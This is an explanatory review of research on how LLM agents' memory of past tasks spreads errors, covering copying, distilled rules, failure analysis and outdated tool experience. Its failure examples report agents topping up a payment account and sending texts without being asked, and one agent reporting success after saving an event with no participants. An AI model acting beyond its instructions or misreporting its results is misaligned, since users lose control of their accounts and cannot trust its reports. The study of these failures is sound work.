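In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this loop in three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path a few seconds ahead, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks and saw one to four past records per task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

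The researchers measured how similar each new input was to the retrieved one, and how similar the two outputs were. For the hospital agent, they compared the questions' embeddings and ran the code through a plagiarism detector. When the inputs were more similar, the outputs tended to be too, a pattern they call experience-following. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task.

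This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The graphs also show running averages, which can rise together simply because the memory grows. The paper describes the driving agent's output similarity as a comparison with the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

In a second, more convincing experiment on the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent performed better from the start, and the gap widened over time when it had been storing everything or letting a model choose what to store. The retrieved tasks were identical in both versions, so errors in the stored paths must have caused the difference, an effect the researchers call error propagation. The experiment doesn't show that the agent repeated each particular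 error, since a bad example could also hurt performance by confusing the model.

When the agent instead stored only paths close to the correct one, it performed worse at first than the version with perfect records but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. Perhaps a model's own good outputs are easier for it to imitate than the official answers.

### One wrong record over three tasks

Suppose the printer company has an agent that answers questions about returns by writing database queries. The database lists every request to return a printer, including ones that customers later cancelled. The agent's memory starts empty.

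| Question | Closest record | Correct count | Agent's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many P200s came back in March? | None | 40 | 50 |
| How many P200s came back in April? | The March query | 60 | 66 |
| How many P300s came back in April? | The April query for the P200 | 30 | 37 |

The agent's March query wrongly includes the cancelled requests. For the April question, the agent finds the March query and changes only the month. For the P300 question, the closest record is the April query, so the agent changes only the model number. Both copies still include the cancelled requests, so all three answers are wrong.

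Correcting the March query before the second task would fix both later counts, but deleting it after the third task would not help because the two copies would still be in the memory.

Copying doesn't necessarily raise the error rate, since the agent copies correct queries too. Suppose the agent follows a past record with probability $c$ and otherwise works from scratch, with an error rate of $e$. Following a wrong record always gives a wrong result. Following a correct one gives a wrong result with probability $d$, perhaps because the new question needs an extra filter. If the agent stores everything, the share of wrong records $x$ settles where

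$$x = c\,[x + (1-x)\,d] + (1-c)\,e$$

With $c$ at 90%, $e$ at 20% and $d$ at zero, $x$ is 20%, the same as working from scratch. But if $d$ is 5%, $x$ rises to 45%, because correct records sometimes lead to errors while wrong records never lead to correct results. If someone checks every result and stores only the correct ones, the agent's error rate falls to 6.5%.

### Choosing what to store and what to delete

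Xiong and colleagues' results have a similar pattern. They started each agent with a small set of records and compared four rules for adding more. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed successfully:

| New records stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
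| Those that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. The best rule for what to store used the correct answers as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, which few companies could afford for every task. Having a model approve what gets stored is more realistic, but it helped a lot in only one case and lowered the driving agent's score.

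The researchers also tried deleting records. One rule removed those that the agent had rarely retrieved of late. It cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its accuracy. Another rule judged each record by the tasks it had served as an example for. After a record had been retrieved $n$ times, with $n$ at least about five, the rule deleted it if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \Phi_m \le \beta$$

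where $\Phi_m$ is the score on the $m$th of those tasks and $\beta$ is a threshold. When the scores came from correct answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When they came from a model, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable judge can store bad records and then delete good ones.

### Errors written into general rules

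Many agents also store lessons drawn from their records. After the three printer queries, a model might write the rule "To count returned printers, count the rows in the returns table". The agent could then apply that rule to a question unlike any of the three, such as which printer has the highest return rate.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways such an error can survive. In propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty record or rule and uses it again. In what they call reproduction, a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, and a model later reads the record of those actions and writes the same error into a new rule. Deleting the old rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

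One study tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The average success rate was 53.5% with a memory of past records, 49.0% with a memory of rules and 49.3% with both. Without memory it was about 41%, so even the rules helped on average.

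Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, averaged 59.9%. It stores records but no rules. For each new task, it either shows the agent some past records as they are or has a model turn them into temporary guidance, which it discards afterwards. The guidance can be a set of useful actions, a plan, or warnings drawn from failures. To choose among these options, the system usually picks the one with the highest value of

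$$\hat{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the option's average reward on similar past tasks, $N$ is the number of those tasks, and $n$ is how many of them used the option. The second term gives rarely used options a bonus.

In the paper's invented example, the task is to heat an egg, and the records include a failed attempt to heat a tomato that the agent wasn't holding. Warnings score 0.65 plus a bonus of 0.54, which is higher than the other options. A model writes a warning not to heat anything the agent isn't holding, and the system deletes the warning after the task.

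The clearest evidence against storing rules comes from comparing a system that discarded its rules with one that kept them for later. Discarding them raised the success rate in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama on household tasks, from 26.7% to 54.7%. Keeping the rules therefore did harm, but the comparison doesn't separate the harm caused by direct reuse from the harm caused by errors that models wrote into new rules.

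Evidence for the second route is thin. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if success was at least 5 points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules were more likely to be suspect if they came from records made under another suspect rule. But those rules may have looked suspect only because the agent retrieved them on harder tasks. A better test would be to plant a false rule, let the agent work under it, delete it, and check whether the same falsehood appears in a new rule. Wang and colleagues accept that discarding guidance wouldn't fully prevent this, because the records still contain actions taken under bad guidance.

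Correct rules can help a lot. On 30 tasks involving phone and web apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on about 7 (23%) without rules, 12 (40%) with correct rules and 6 (20%) with wrong ones. Having GPT-5.5 vet each new rule raised a rule-based memory's success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46%, but adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence cut its success from 56% to 44%.

### Tasks that agents fail only with memory

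Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked at what goes wrong in individual cases. They collected 355 failures by agents with five kinds of memory, all on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each failure, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the failed attempt with a successful one, found where they first diverged and chose one of five causes:

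| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 (20%) | A rule stated that a task to look at a vase under a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the vase is beside it, but the agent has to hold the vase |
| The memory was out of scope | 41 (12%) | A rule about replying to requests for information led the agent to send a text that nobody had asked for |
| The agent misused a sound memory | 45 (13%) | A rule that an order's items can change only once led the agent to assume that its address could change repeatedly |
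| The agent missed a better memory | 28 (8%) | The agent followed a rule about searching contacts but not one about reading every page of results, and missed a friend |
| No link to memory | 171 (48%) | The agent topped up a payment account without being asked, which none of its rules suggested |

The judge linked the mistake to a memory the agent had followed in 52% of the failures. It did so only if the agent referred to the memory in its reasoning, or took steps that were in the memory but not in the successful attempt. Lee and colleagues accept that these labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be what produced the failure. Only some of the linked cases are clear reproduction errors, because an agent that misreads a sound rule isn't repeating the rule.

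The causes of failure varied with the type of memory. Wrong items caused 31 of the 101 failures with ExpeL, which stores free-form rules, but only 2 of the 68 with AWM, which stores procedures from successful attempts. AWM's procedures were more often out of scope or misused.

The 48% with no link to memory is unsurprising, because agents don't behave the same way every time. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of attempts at tasks it had usually solved before. With a memory of short lessons, it failed 6.5%. Counting failures on previously solved tasks without such a comparison would greatly overstate the damage from memory.

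### Linking each lesson to its source

Reading one of the attempts behind the false rule about the lamp could have exposed the error. In that attempt, the lamp was already on with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links every lesson to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full log. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

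Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. Three earlier memory methods scored between 80.3 and 81.7. The links cut the failure rate on usually solved tasks from 6.5% to 4.5%, and reduced the number of failures that the judge attributed to wrong or out-of-scope lessons from 26 to 13. The links also raised the cost per task by 17%.

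Lee and colleagues credit these gains to the source material, but WikiTrace, the version with links, also had extra instructions on when to doubt a lesson. On the three text-based games, it beat the lessons-only version even in attempts where the agent never opened a source. The agent also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those attempts, so the instructions alone may have made it more selective. Giving the lessons-only agent the same instructions but no links would separate the two effects.

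### When a past case is worth following

The benefits of memory are easiest to see on difficult tasks. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, records of earlier work on the same software project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, its success rate rose from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, it had little room to improve. Its success rate was 94% without memory and averaged 93.5% across five memory systems when the records included unrelated work, a difference too small to mean much by itself.

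Chen and colleagues also read failed attempts at tasks that the agent had solved three times without memory. In 115 of these attempts, a memory visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program or at the wrong stage, sometimes after it had already found the right file.

An agent can retrieve a procedure for a task that looks similar but has the opposite goal. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that did this when it had to find a living thing in a simulated science lab. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on tasks that an agent without memory solved. Linking opposing records, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning from the other, raised the average score on the science tasks from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links and to 96.7 when a rule placed them.

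A record can also match the new task perfectly and still be out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on calendar, to-do and email tools that changed without warning. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". The tool description gave the new name, but the agent still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request and saved an event with no participants, and the agent reported success. Agents that hadn't used the old version mostly got such tasks right, so the errors clearly came from repeating earlier work.

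Whether experience helped depended on what else the agent could find out. Some documentation gave only the range of a value, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4, without stating which end was highest. Agents with no experience then succeeded 63% of the time, those with current experience 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%. If $p$ is the chance that the tool hasn't changed, experience pays off on average when

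$$100p + 23(1-p) > 63$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 52%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, and those with outdated experience 26% to 49%. Taking the midpoints of those ranges, $p$ would have to be above about 90%. An agent should therefore be much more willing to follow a past case when it has no other way to find the answer.

The agents in the study didn't distinguish current experience from outdated experience. With either kind, at most 6% of them looked at the documentation before acting. More experience lowered their success rate after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

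Announcing that the tool had been updated raised the success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the standing instructions. The instruction also barely helped when the documentation was incomplete. Telling the agent to look at the saved result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

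Experience-following can also spread useful behavior. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a handwritten one that ended by checking the saved result, 84% of the agents copied the check, and the success rate after a change was 88%. A developer who stores past work as examples could include such a check in every record.
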